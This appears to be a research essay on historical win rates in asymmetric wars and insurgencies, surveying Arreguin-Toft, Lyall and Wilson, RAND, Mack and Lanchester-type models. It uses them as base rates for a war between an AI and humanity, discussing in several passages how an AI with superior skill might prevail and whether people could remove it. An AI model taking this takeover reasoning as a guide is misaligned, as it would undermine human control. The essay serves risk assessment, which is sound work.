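The 2001 article lists every war by name, and its totals differ slightly from the book's. The strong actor failed in 23 of the listed wars that began in 1950 or later. Seven of these were over French or Portuguese rule in Africa, including Algeria, and an eighth was over British rule in Cyprus. European empires of that sort no longer exist. But even without these eight wars and Britain's success in Kenya, the strong actor won only 20 of the remaining 35, or 57 per cent. The end of the empires therefore explains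 part of the decline, but not most of it.

Some entries are also parts of the same conflict. Vietnam appears twice, as a war in South Vietnam from 1960 to 1965 and another from 1965 to 1975, and both count as failures.

### Counting insurgencies

Many of the wars Arreguin-Toft counted were fought between regular armies. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected to combining these with guerrilla wars, because defeat may have different causes in each. They also thought the ten-to-one cut-off was arbitrary and might bias the sample. Their data set has 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, nearly half of which were missing from the four main databases they checked.

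Lyall and Wilson included an insurgency only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels relied on guerrilla warfare. They left out wars still going on at the start of 2006. The government won if it destroyed the insurgents' organisation or ended the war without political concessions. The war was a draw if the government granted some of the insurgents' demands, and the government lost if it granted all or nearly all of them. In the win rates, draws count as losses for the government.

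Enterline and Magagnoli's *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed* covers only wars in which a foreign power fought insurgents in another country, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. They found 66 such wars, and the foreign power won 40 of them.

In *Paths to Victory* (2013), RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, studied 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. It counted each mixed outcome as a win for the side that came off better, and left twelve wars out of its main analysis. One of the twelve had no clear result. In the other eleven, including Algeria, a colonial or white-minority government was fighting "against the tide of history", and RAND judged that larger forces had decided the outcome. The government won 28 of the remaining 59 wars.

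| Count | Wars | Earlier win rate | Later win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arreguin-Toft | 198 very unequal wars | 88% (1800–1849) | 49% (1950–1999) |
| Lyall and Wilson, great powers | Insurgencies | 81% (before the First World War) | 40% (after it) |
| Lyall and Wilson, other states | Insurgencies | 80% (before the First World War) | 33% (after it) |
| Enterline and Magagnoli | 66 insurgencies against foreign powers | 72% (before 1946) | 48% (after the Second World War) |
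| RAND | 59 insurgencies | none | 47% (1944–2010) |

All the counts that go back far enough show a steep fall. Because they cover many of the same wars, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, but the pattern does not depend on one scholar's coding.

Lyall and Wilson's figures imply that governments won a little over half of all insurgencies since 1800, well below Arreguin-Toft's 71 per cent. One reason is that more than half of the wars they count date from after 1917. Another is that they set no minimum gap in power between the two sides. Some of the governments in their data, and in RAND's, were poor and disorganised, with armies not much better than the rebels'. The great-power row is more useful for seeing how very powerful states fare.

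Leaving out the colonial wars made sense for RAND's purpose, which was to learn which methods work against insurgents. It is harder to defend in a base rate, because if the tide of history can beat a strong army, it is one of the reasons strong armies lose. Counting all eleven as government defeats would lower the governments' win rate to 28 in 70, or 40 per cent.

Arreguin-Toft's count ends in 2003, Lyall and Wilson's in 2005 and RAND's in 2010, so none of them reflects the Taliban's return to power in 2021.

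### Disputes that never became wars

A list of wars leaves out every dispute in which one side gave in without fighting, and a very strong state often gets what it wants this way. Arreguin-Toft mentions that power can also "cow" opponents "into concessions", but the table does not include such concessions.

In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states gave in, and the next year the Soviet Union occupied and annexed them without a war. Finland refused, fought for over three months, and lost about a tenth of its territory. Arreguin-Toft's list includes the Soviet victory over Finland but leaves out the Baltic states, from which the Soviet Union got far more.

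To know how often strong sides get their way, we would need to count these cases too:

strong side's success rate = share of disputes where the weak side gives in + (share that become wars × win rate in those wars)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the weak side backs down in half of all disputes, the strong side backs down in a tenth, and the other 40 per cent become wars. If the strong side wins half of the wars, it gets its way in 50 + (40 × 0.5), or 70 per cent, of disputes. Someone who looked only at the wars would think the two sides were evenly matched. The real shares are unknown, and people could disagree about what counts as a dispute.

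The weak sides that do fight are also not typical. They usually have some reason to think they can hold out, such as mountains, a friendly neighbour or an enemy with little patience. A win rate based on these wars measures how strong states do against opponents who thought their chances were good enough to resist.

Strong sides choose their wars too, which biases the figures in the opposite direction. If powerful states mostly avoid wars they expect to lose, their record will look better than it would if they had to fight everyone. The United States, for example, did not invade Pakistan to reach the Taliban's leaders, so the figures include no American failure there. Even so, powerful states failed in about half of the unequal wars of the late twentieth century, which suggests they were not very good at predicting which wars they would lose.

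It is hard to say which bias is larger. When the gap in power is very wide, the weak side has much more reason to give in than the strong side has to back down, so the published win rates probably understate how often a much stronger side gets its way. But this is a judgement about incentives that no list of wars can confirm.

The rules for including wars create a smaller bias in the same direction. Lyall and Wilson required 100 casualties on each side, and the list of wars behind RAND's earlier study, from 2010, had a similar rule about deaths. These rules help separate wars from massacres, but they also exclude rebellions that a government crushed while losing few of its own people. Lyall and Wilson say that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely too few, especially because some governments destroyed insurgent groups and their societies entirely. The stronger side won those missing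 wars, so its win rate has probably fallen even more since the nineteenth century than they found.

### What counts as strength

Arreguin-Toft's formula for a side's power leaves out technology, organisation and skill. He treats technology as something that multiplies or divides that power.

Britain and France defeated China in the Second Opium War (1856–60), Japan defeated China in 1894–95, and Israel defeated several Arab states in six days in 1967. Arreguin-Toft's list counts all three wars as failures of the strong actor because the losers had more people and soldiers. They are poor evidence that advanced armies lose to primitive ones, since in each war a smaller force with better weapons or better organisation beat a larger one.

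In some of the 29 per cent of wars that strong actors failed to win, the side counted as weaker succeeded through superior technology and planning. That weakens the case of a sceptic about AI risk who might cite the whole figure as evidence that these advantages often fail. If an AI began with few soldiers and no population but a large lead in skill, the Opium War would be a better comparison than Vietnam, and a worrying one.

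The insurgency counts are less prone to this problem, since the government usually had the better weapons. But they do not measure intelligence, and no war has had a gap between its sides like the one between a superintelligence and people.

### What counts as losing

These counts can record a strong actor as failing even when no one defeated it. The Korean War counts as a strong-actor failure because it was a stalemate that ended close to where it had begun. In Djibouti, a small state in East Africa, the government ended an insurgency in the early 1990s by giving two rebel leaders cabinet seats, and the rebels disarmed in return. Lyall and Wilson count this as a draw, which lowers the win rate for governments even though Djibouti's government stayed in power.

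The end date a researcher chooses for a war can also change the result. Arreguin-Toft ends Sri Lanka's war with the Tamil rebels in 1990 and counts it as a failure for the government. RAND treats the conflict as a single war that lasted until 2009, when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the rebels. An early end date has the opposite effect for Afghanistan, which Arreguin-Toft's book presents as a war that the United States won in a few months in 2002. Overall, the book reports that the stronger side won 71.5 per cent of 200 wars, or 143. We get the same figure by adding Afghanistan and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to the 198 wars in the table and counting both as victories.

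Changing one or two wars in a dataset hardly affects the average, but a stricter or looser definition of success can change a study's conclusions. Zhukov's *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* examines almost 200 insurgencies to see whether democracies do better or worse against them than other governments. Democracies did somewhat better, but how much being a democracy mattered compared with other factors depended on how strictly Zhukov defined success.

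In most of these wars, the stronger side lost in the sense that it failed to get what it wanted from a place it could leave. Much weaker opponents rarely destroy or conquer a strong actor, and we can learn very little from the figures about how often they do. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether an AI would achieve a particular aim than about whether people could get rid of it.

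### Which rate to use

Since 1800, a side with a large advantage in people and soldiers has won about 70 per cent of the wars it has fought, and since 1950 about half. Great powers fighting guerrillas have done worse, winning about 40 per cent of the time since the First World War. These rates apply only once a war has started. They show that great strength does not make victory nearly certain, but they do not show that the stronger side usually loses, except in guerrilla wars of the past century if draws count as losses.

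Every war in Arreguin-Toft's table met the same ten-to-one threshold for the strong actor's advantage, yet its chances of winning fell by about 40 percentage points over time. The size of the advantage therefore cannot be all that decides these wars. Scholars have suggested other causes for the decline, including nationalism, impatient voters, foreign help for insurgents and armies built around vehicles.

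The right base rate for a war between an AI and humanity therefore depends on which period the war would resemble. If strong states began to lose more often because of something an AI would also face, such as people who refuse foreign rule, the recent figure of about half is the natural starting point. If they began to lose more often because their own voters tired of fighting, an AI without voters might do as well as the empires of the early nineteenth century, which won nearly nine wars in ten.

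## Why do stronger sides give up wars they could go on fighting?

At the height of the Vietnam War, only about a quarter of one per cent of the American population was serving in Vietnam. France gave up its war in Indochina within months of losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, though the battle involved only 3 per cent of its forces there. Both countries had the means to go on fighting. Political scientists disagree about why strong states give up such wars, and their explanations imply different things about what a weaker side needs to win.

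### When only one side is fighting for survival

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that the limit on both countries was political. Insurgents in a poor country cannot invade the powerful state they are fighting, but that state can occupy theirs. The war is therefore total for the weak side and limited for the strong side, which will survive whatever happens. The strong side can replace any army it loses, so the insurgents can win only by destroying its political ability to keep fighting.

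When a country's survival is at stake, the war comes before everything else. Britain suspended elections during the Second World War, and the bombing of Dresden caused little moral outrage there. A limited war has to compete with other uses of money and attention. Taxpayers ask why they should pay for it, conscripts ask why they should die in it, and people who would overlook brutal methods in a fight for survival begin to object to them. The quarrel itself uses up time and goodwill that politicians want for other things. Mack thought leaders usually gave in because they had no choice, not because they had come to see the war as wrong.

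The insurgents, then, must avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses. The stronger side has no easy way to stop them. If it spreads its troops out to control territory, small garrisons become vulnerable, and if it concentrates them, it leaves other places unguarded. Sending more troops helps with both problems but makes the war more unpopular at home. After the Tet Offensive, in which the Viet Cong suffered heavy losses, Washington refused its generals' request for reinforcements for the first time.

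The side with far fewer losses can still quit first. For example, suppose each side will accept a fixed total number of deaths before it quits, and suffers a constant number each year.

years a side lasts = deaths it will bear ÷ deaths it suffers per year

| | Strong side | Weak side |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths it will bear | 40,000 | 800,000 |
| Deaths per year | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Years before it quits | 8 | 16 |

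The weak side will bear twenty times as many deaths as the strong side. The strong side kills ten people for every one it loses, so it gives up after eight years, when its enemy could have fought for another eight. To outlast the weak side, it would have to kill more than twenty for every one it lost. Heavier bombing might achieve that ratio, but it might also anger the survivors and raise the number of deaths they will bear. The strong side could also achieve it by reducing its own losses, and a side that suffered no losses of any kind would never have to stop, however little it cared about winning.

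Real wars are less simple, partly because the weaker side can often choose how fast to fight. North Vietnam cut back its operations in 1969 and waited for American public opinion to force President Nixon to withdraw. Slower fighting also kills fewer of the stronger side's soldiers, so waiting works only if the stronger side is also running out of money or patience.

Mack's article contained two forecasts that we can now check. Portugal was a dictatorship fighting rebels in three African colonies. Mack described a ruling elite split over whether the wars were worth it, with younger officials looking towards Europe rather than Africa. In April 1974, after Mack had finished the main text, military officers overthrew the dictatorship, and Portugal soon gave up the colonies. Mack also thought it increasingly possible that Britain would withdraw from Northern Ireland, where the Irish Republican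 Army (IRA) was fighting to end British rule, but Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

Unlike in Algeria, most people in Northern Ireland wanted Britain to stay. Mack also found it hard to explain Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where the Soviet Union crushed resistance quickly. Neither country could invade the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders thought that losing either would open a gap in their defences and encourage revolt elsewhere. Mack accepted that a strong side with important interests would be harder to wear down. This concession is sensible, but it means that we cannot tell how much a state cares about a war from its strength alone.

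Arreguin-Toft makes this objection. Britain fought the Boers, who had two tiny republics in southern Africa, because it believed its sea route to India depended on the region. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility, and held back mainly because they feared a war with China. The power gap also doesn't explain why outcomes changed over time. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with about 15,000 troops, but after 1946 nearly 200,000 could not hold it.

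The reasoning can also become circular, because if we infer resolve from the result, the side that quit will always turn out to have cared less. Mack avoids this by inferring resolve from the structure of the war, but the exceptions show that the structure is an unreliable guide to resolve.

### Matching and mismatched strategies

Arreguin-Toft agrees that long wars wear down a strong side politically, and argues that whether a war becomes long depends on how the two sides' strategies fit together. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its armed forces, while an indirect strategy attacks the enemy's will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what Arreguin-Toft calls barbarism, which includes reprisals against civilians, concentration camps and bombing without military value.

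This gives four pairings, and Arreguin-Toft finds all of them in Vietnam.

| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Example from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong side | Battles between American and North Vietnamese regular units |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side | American search-and-destroy missions against the Viet Cong |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak side | Bombing of North Vietnam, which defended itself with fighters and missiles |
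| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side | The Phoenix programme, which killed Viet Cong leaders and organisers |

When the two approaches match, the weak side has no protection from the strong side's advantage. In a battle between regular armies, the more powerful one usually wins. Barbarism can defeat guerrillas because it attacks the people who feed and inform them, or the places where they hide. Russia spent decades fighting Muslim tribes in the Caucasus, whose fighters attacked its columns and then hid in the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down enough forest to bring up heavy artillery and shell the mountain strongholds, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

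When the two sides' approaches differ, the war drags on. An army built for pitched battles chases guerrillas who refuse to fight that way, and kills civilians it cannot tell apart from them. Bombing meant to break a country's will often strengthens that will. Delay hurts the strong side more because its leaders and public expected an easy victory. Even if their side is slowly winning, those leaders must either escalate or look incompetent.

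The theory could also explain why strong sides began to lose more often. After the Second World War, the great powers built armies to fight one another with tanks and aircraft, while rebels from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China. Armies cannot quickly replace their equipment, training and habits, so mismatched wars became more common.

The statistics support the central claim. In the 2001 article, strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched and 37 per cent of those in which they differed. The matched wars lasted 2.7 years on average and the mismatched ones 4.9. The 2005 book reports nearly the same win rates, and a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the number of wars they are based on. The wins and failures below are derived from those figures.

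| Approaches | Wars | Strong side won | Strong side failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 116 | 35 |
| Opposite | 22 | 8 | 14 |

The difference in win rates is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the theory accounts for few of the defeats. In 35 of the 49 wars that strong sides failed to win, the two sides' approaches matched, and Arreguin-Toft's theory predicts that the strong side wins in such cases.

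The theory also explains little of the long decline. Mismatched wars rose from about 6 per cent of the total in 1800–1849 to 22 per cent in 1950–1998. If we keep the two win rates fixed, at 77 and 36 per cent, the effect of that rise is

(0.22 − 0.06) × (77 − 36) ≈ 7 percentage points

The strong side's win rate actually fell by about 40 points, so most of the decline must have come from something else.

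The coding also has problems. Most of the wars involved a single pairing of strategies, but more than a fifth involved several, and Arreguin-Toft reduced each of these to one. The Boer War of 1899–1902 began with regular battles, turned into a guerrilla war, and ended with Boer civilians in British concentration camps. He coded it by its last phase, which makes it a matched war that the strong side won. For Vietnam, he judged the four pairings as a whole and coded the war as mismatched. These choices are defensible, but with only 22 mismatched wars, a few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably.

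The definition of barbarism is a more serious problem. A bombing campaign that harmed civilians could count as barbarism if the strong side continued it after its own damage assessments had cast doubt on whether it was working. A campaign that succeeded quickly would not meet that test, so some of the failure attributed to barbarism results from how it is defined.

Souva (2007), reviewing Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that armies also don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and leaders' personalities all affect the choice, and may affect the result too. Guerrilla warfare requires somewhere to hide and a friendly population. A weak side with both might do well for those reasons, whatever its enemy's strategy. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because some weak sides take up guerrilla warfare only after their regular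 armies have lost. Souva also wanted to know how often guerrilla warfare fails, which the book does not report separately.

Algeria is also awkward for the theory, but for a different reason. French torture in Algiers was barbarism against guerrillas, which should favour the stronger side, and it did break the FLN's network there. Arreguin-Toft answers that barbarism can win a war but lose the peace, since it turned French opinion against the war and renewed Algerian resistance. That seems historically accurate, but France was fighting to keep governing Algeria, so it is hard to say that it had won the war.

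### Do democracies lose because they are democracies?

A democracy fighting insurgents can protect its own soldiers by using heavier firepower, which kills more civilians, or it can hold back and lose more soldiers. *How democracies lose small wars* (Merom, 2003) argues that modern democracies cannot find a winning balance between the casualties and the brutality their citizens will tolerate. In Merom's account, a critical minority at home turns against the war, and the decisive contest moves from the battlefield to public debate. The main cases are France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon, and the book also discusses the United States in Vietnam.

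Algeria fits this account well, though Mack thought the war's burden on the French did more to create opposition than the suffering of Algerians did. Mack also doubted that the type of government was the main cause. Dictatorships can censor news and ban protests, but their elites still argue about money and priorities, as Portugal's did.

Merom's claim is hard to test by studying only democracies that lost. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, criticises most earlier research for looking only at democracies, so that it could not show whether dictatorships do any better. Simply comparing the two would also mislead, because democracies typically fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers in wars they chose, while most autocracies face rebels at home. If occupiers tend to lose, democracies will have a worse record even if elections and a free press make no difference.

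Lyall compared democracies with autocracies that fought insurgencies in similar circumstances between 1800 and 2005, and found no detectable relationship between democracy and either who won or how long the war lasted. This technique, called matching, can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. Opposing effects could also have cancelled out, for example, if democracies lose patience sooner but make fewer enemies. Still, the study is much better evidence about democracies in general than three famous defeats.

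Other evidence from autocracies' wars supports the same point. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a RAND study found that autocracies won outright in 16 of the 40 insurgencies they fought and lost 12, with mostly mixed results in the rest. The writer considers this almost as good as the democracies' record. Nazi Germany failed to defeat the partisans in Yugoslavia, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, though both had few qualms about killing civilians.

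In *How Great Nations Can Win Small Wars*, Henkin adds that democracies are less gentle and more patient than Merom suggests. Henkin cites the American bombing of Vietnam as an example of their harshness. Britain fought communist guerrillas in Malaya for twelve years and won, and Henkin also counts its long campaign against the IRA as a success. Henkin believes citizens will support a long war if they think it is just, and that leaders gave up before the public did in Algeria and Vietnam. The Algerian evidence is mixed, because de Gaulle moved first to end the war but most French voters then supported him.

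Merom may well be right about how France lost Algeria, but a dictatorship in the same position might have lost in another way, perhaps through a coup by tired officers. On present evidence, a government that doesn't depend on voters cannot count on doing much better against insurgents than a democracy.

### What the strong side wants

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan focuses on what the strong side is trying to achieve, which the theories so far barely address. An army can seize a city, destroy a factory or drive out a government without anyone's consent. Other aims require the target to cooperate, for example by obeying a new government or ending its support for rebels. Powerful states find those aims harder to achieve, because the people on the other side decide how much they will suffer before they comply.

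The bombing of North Vietnam shows the difference. The United States wanted the North's government to stop supporting the war in the South. McNamara said in 1966 that the United States was not trying to destroy or overthrow that government. American bombers could destroy bridges without Hanoi's consent, but they could not end its support for the war unless Hanoi chose to stop. American planners assumed Hanoi would stop at some level of losses, but they did not know what that level was. By 1967 McNamara had concluded that reaching it would mean something close to genocide.

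Resolve alone does not explain why the United States defeated the Taliban in two months and then failed against them over twenty years. The difference between its aims does. Driving the Taliban out of Kabul required force, but keeping an American-backed government there required millions of Afghans to accept it and some of them to fight for it. A strong state can also wrongly judge its chances of achieving the harder aim by its success at the easier one.

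The two kinds of aim are often hard to separate, however. An army that takes territory usually needs someone to govern it, so even conquest may come to depend on cooperation. Strong states can also sometimes force people to cooperate. The Soviet Union got the obedient governments it wanted in Hungary and Czechoslovakia because it had enough troops nearby and found local communists willing to run both countries.

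Aims are also hard to separate from resolve. A state that feels its survival is threatened may try to destroy its enemy, while one with less at stake may prefer to bomb its enemy into changing a policy. If the bombing fails, the cause could be the aim or the weaker resolve behind it. The distinction is still useful because we can often tell what a state wants before a war begins, but rarely how much it will endure.

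### Help from outside

Jeffrey Record's *Beating Goliath* (2007) emphasised outside help in explaining insurgent victories. In terms of the worked example, foreign weapons let the weak side do more damage to its enemy each year. Food, money and training help it recover from its own losses. Sanctuary gives it more control over the pace of the war.

The winners in Vietnam and in both Afghan wars had help of this kind, but the FLN won even after the Morice Line had largely cut it off from its sanctuary in Tunisia. A powerful ally can also limit what the stronger side dares to do, as China did in Vietnam.

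Arreguin-Toft checked whether outside help could explain the apparent effect of strategy. Among weak sides that received no such help, those in mismatched wars were still about three times as likely to win as those in matched wars. Strategy therefore seems to matter independently of outside help, though the test gives less evidence about how much the help matters. Outside help is also hard to measure. Souva notes that European arms makers in the age of imperialism sold weapons around the world, even to countries their own governments disliked, so a rebel army with no official backer might still have had modern rifles.

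Foreign governments also choose whom to help. They may prefer rebels who already look capable of winning, in which case aid will be correlated with victory even where it made little difference. Or they may send more aid to rebels in trouble, which would hide its benefits. Vietnam and Afghanistan at least show how the help worked in practice, and North Vietnam's tank invasions are hard to imagine without foreign tanks.

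Outsiders can also pressure the stronger side. When Indonesian nationalists fought the Dutch in the late 1940s, the United States threatened to cut off the aid that was rebuilding the Netherlands unless the Dutch reached a settlement. Mack called this threat the critical factor, which is hard to reconcile with the claim, later in the same article, that every defeated power withdrew because of dissent at home.

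### What the weak side needs

Together, these theories suggest the following conditions for a weak side's victory. Not all of them are necessary, since the FLN won without a secure sanctuary, but a weak side that lacked most of them would have little reason to expect to succeed as the Viet Cong and the Taliban did.

1. The weak side will endure much more than the strong side, usually because it is fighting for survival or independence and its enemy is not.
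2. Its people believe that resistance offers them more than surrender does.
3. It can refuse battle on the strong side's terms, and has forests, mountains, cities or a population in which to hide.
4. Enough people supply it with food, information and recruits.
5. It can keep imposing costs that the strong side cares about, for years if necessary.
6. People on the strong side who bear those costs, or object to the war, can influence whether it continues.
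7. The strong side is unable or unwilling to kill or remove the population that supports the resistance.
8. The strong side wants something that it cannot simply seize or destroy, and needs at least some people to cooperate.
9. Outsiders provide weapons, money or refuge, or restrain the strong side.

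## Why is a hidden enemy hard to defeat with superior firepower?

Soldiers can aim only at people they have found and recognised. Insurgents dress like civilians and live among them, and many of those civilians know who the insurgents are but keep quiet. The difficulty of telling insurgents from civilians is called the identification problem. An army that cannot solve it has to leave the insurgents alone or risk killing civilians, however good its weapons are.

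### Aimed fire and blind fire

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published simple equations describing how two forces destroy each other. Military modellers came to use them widely to estimate losses (Fain, 1977, *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*).

Suppose that R regular soldiers fight G guerrillas in the open, where everyone can see whom they are shooting at. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and how well they shoot:

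dR/dt = −bG

dG/dt = −aR

Here dR/dt is the change in the number of regulars per day, b is the number of regulars that one guerrilla puts out of action per day, and a is the number of guerrillas that one regular puts out of action. Dividing the first equation by the second gives aR dR = bG dG, which means that aR² − bG² stays the same throughout the battle. The regulars therefore win if, at the start,

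aR² > bG²

If both sides shoot equally well, the larger one wins.

Seymour Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, changed one term. Guerrillas in an ambush can see the regulars, but the regulars have to fire blindly into the area where they think the guerrillas are. How many they hit now depends on how many guerrillas are there to be hit, as well as on how many soldiers are firing:

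dR/dt = −bG

dG/dt = −aRG

Dividing again gives aR dR = b dG, so this time the quantity that stays the same is (a/2)R² − bG. If the guerrillas are wiped out while some regulars remain, that quantity must be positive. The regulars therefore win only if, using the starting numbers,

aR² > 2bG

Take 1,000 guerrillas, each of whom puts one regular out of action every hundred days, so that b = 0.01. Let a be 0.0000001, meaning that each regular's blind fire removes one ten-millionth of the guerrilla force per day. Then

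R² > (2 × 0.01 × 1,000) ÷ 0.0000001 = 200,000,000

and the regulars need about 14,100 troops. If they could aim as well as the guerrillas, anything over 1,000 would do. Even winning is expensive. A force of 20,000 would lose almost 5,900 soldiers in destroying 1,000 guerrillas.

| Case | Regulars needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 14,100 |
| Each guerrilla half as deadly (b halved) | 10,000 |
| Regulars' blind fire four times as effective (a quadrupled) | 7,100 |
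| Blind fire a hundred times as effective | 1,400 |
| Only 100 guerrillas | 4,500 |

In the last row, there are a tenth as many guerrillas, but the regulars still need almost a third as many troops because a small band is harder to hit by chance. The regulars' required advantage therefore rises from 14:1 to 45:1.

The value of *a* depends partly on weapons and partly on the area the troops have to fire into. *Lanchester combat models* describes a version in which the effect of unaimed fire is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy is spread. If a tip narrows the search from 100 square kilometres to one, *a* rises a hundredfold with the same guns. Achieving the same increase through firepower would take a hundred times as many shells, most of which would fall where there are no guerrillas. So *a* largely represents information, and it is the quantity that a more intelligent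 opponent might raise, though the model leaves open how far.

Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat regulars who had superior numbers and weapons. He thought the regulars could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that it would be extremely hard to reduce the high ratios of troops to guerrillas seen in successful campaigns. But the model is crude, because it assumes that both sides fight to the finish and that nobody runs away, negotiates or joins up. Lanchester's equations fit some historical battles well and others badly, so 14,100 is an illustration rather than a forecast. Guerrillas also lose their protection when they gather in large numbers to take a town, as the Viet Cong did in the Tet Offensive.

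### When force creates insurgents

Shots that miss a guerrilla in a village may hit a civilian, whose relatives may then join the insurgency. Deitchman's model leaves this out. *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman, 2009) includes it, linking the government's information to civilian deaths, those deaths to support for the insurgents, and that support to recruitment.

A simplified version needs three quantities. F is the number of people the government's forces kill per day, μ (mu) is the share of them who are insurgents because good information guided the attack, and θ (theta) is the number of new insurgents that each civilian death produces. The number of insurgents, I, then changes like this:

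dI/dt = θ(1 − μ)F − μF

The first term is recruitment and the second is losses. The insurgency shrinks only if μ is greater than θ(1 − μ), which rearranges to

μ > θ ÷ (1 + θ)

Firepower (F) cancels out of the condition that determines whether the insurgency shrinks or grows. More firepower only makes the insurgency shrink faster if the information is good enough, or grow faster if it is not.

Suppose every four civilian deaths produce one new insurgent, so θ is 0.25 and the threshold is 20 per cent. If 30 of every 100 people killed are insurgents, the 70 civilian deaths bring in about 17 recruits, and the insurgency loses about 13 people overall. If only 10 of the 100 are insurgents, the 90 civilian deaths bring in about 22 recruits, and the insurgency gains about 12.

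The government's information probably gets worse as it succeeds, because a smaller insurgency moves fewer weapons, holds fewer meetings and has fewer members who might talk. Suppose that μ is 50 per cent when there are 5,000 insurgents and falls in proportion to their number. At 2,000 insurgents, μ reaches the 20 per cent threshold, and the insurgency stays at about that size for as long as the government keeps shooting.

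Kress and Szechtman's full model, which also tracks the government's losses and reinforcements, similarly implies that force alone can contain the insurgency but not eradicate it, even on assumptions that favour the government. *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), INFORMS's summary for the public, applied this to the Taliban, who in the end were not even contained.

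Some governments have nevertheless destroyed insurgencies, as Sri Lanka did in 2009. The model's pessimistic result depends on the assumption that civilian deaths keep driving people to join the insurgents even when they are nearly beaten, and many people would hesitate to join at that point. A government can also stop shooting when its information runs out and rely on arrests, amnesties or a political settlement.

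### Selective and indiscriminate violence

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gave a different reason why indiscriminate violence fails. Most civilians want to survive and will cooperate with whichever side gives them the best chance. Selective violence punishes particular people for what they have done, so if an army kills only the insurgents' helpers, people have a reason to stop helping. Indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a whole village, punishes everyone in a group, so staying neutral offers no protection and joining the insurgents may be safer.

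An army that wants to attack only its hidden enemies needs their names, which usually come from neighbours. Kalyvas argued that neighbours will inform only where one side has enough control to protect them from revenge. Some also lie to settle private quarrels, so an army with plenty of informers may still have the wrong names.

Evidence from the bombed hamlets of South Vietnam supports Kalyvas's view that indiscriminate violence backfires, but evidence from Chechnya does not. In a 2009 study, Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to the others. Zhukov later offered a way to reconcile such findings in *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, which Inkstick Media's *A Desert Called Peace* introduces. He argued that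 government violence inflames a rebellion up to some threshold, beyond which the rebels can no longer recruit.

If Zhukov is right, hiding among civilians protects insurgents only from an enemy unwilling or unable to go past that threshold. An army prepared to kill or deport everyone in a region does not need to identify anyone. In the simplified model above, θ would collapse because nobody would be left to recruit.

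### Armies in vehicles

Lyall and Wilson think modern armies' reliance on vehicles has made insurgents harder to identify. Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from the places they fought in, so their soldiers dealt with local people constantly and learned who was who. After the First World War, armies came to depend on vehicles, and on fuel and spare parts from far away. Their soldiers live on large bases and see local people mostly from inside vehicles, so they find it harder to tell whom to reward or punish. On this theory, the equipment that helps armies win conventional battles also helps explain why governments' win rates against insurgents fell.

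Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies did worse in the 286 insurgencies they studied. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had relatively few vehicles and patrolled largely on foot, did better than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division. But the 4th was based in Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, and might have struggled there on foot too. The wider pattern may also have other causes, because nationalism, literacy and radio spread during the same decades as armoured vehicles.

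Other scholars have disputed the thesis, as Mehrl recounts in *Rage and the Machines?* (2023). Smith and Toronto rejected it in 2010, and later studies qualified it. Armour might even help soldiers avoid killing civilians, because well-protected troops can more safely wait until they are sure of a target. Van Wie and Walden call this idea armored restraint in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?* (2023).

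If mechanised armies cannot tell insurgents from civilians, they should kill more civilians. Mehrl tested this implication of the thesis on conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and found no clear relationship between the number of armoured vehicles per soldier and the number of civilians whom government forces deliberately killed, although the estimates were very imprecise. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when they faced more mechanised armies. Having almost five armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, rather than none, was associated with 190 more civilians killed by rebels each year in one version of the analysis and 590 more in another.

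Mehrl suggests that vehicles leave an army with less information but make it better at fighting, and that the two effects roughly cancel out in how the army treats civilians. In this account, the rebels face a stronger enemy, lose voluntary support and turn to coercion. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit others. At the least, mechanisation looks like a trade-off and unlikely to be the main reason that strong armies lose.

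### Tips from civilians

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) treats counterinsurgency as a contest for information. It describes wars like the American one in Iraq, where some civilians know what the insurgents are doing and the army can stop almost any attack it hears about in time, so the insurgents depend on the population's silence.

Their model has a simple rule for when a community will break that silence:

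v + g > n

Here v is the violence the rebels bring to the area, g is the value of the services the government provides, and n is how strongly the community prefers the rebels for other reasons. Rebels have to limit their violence so that people don't inform on them, and the government can get information by providing clean water and electricity.

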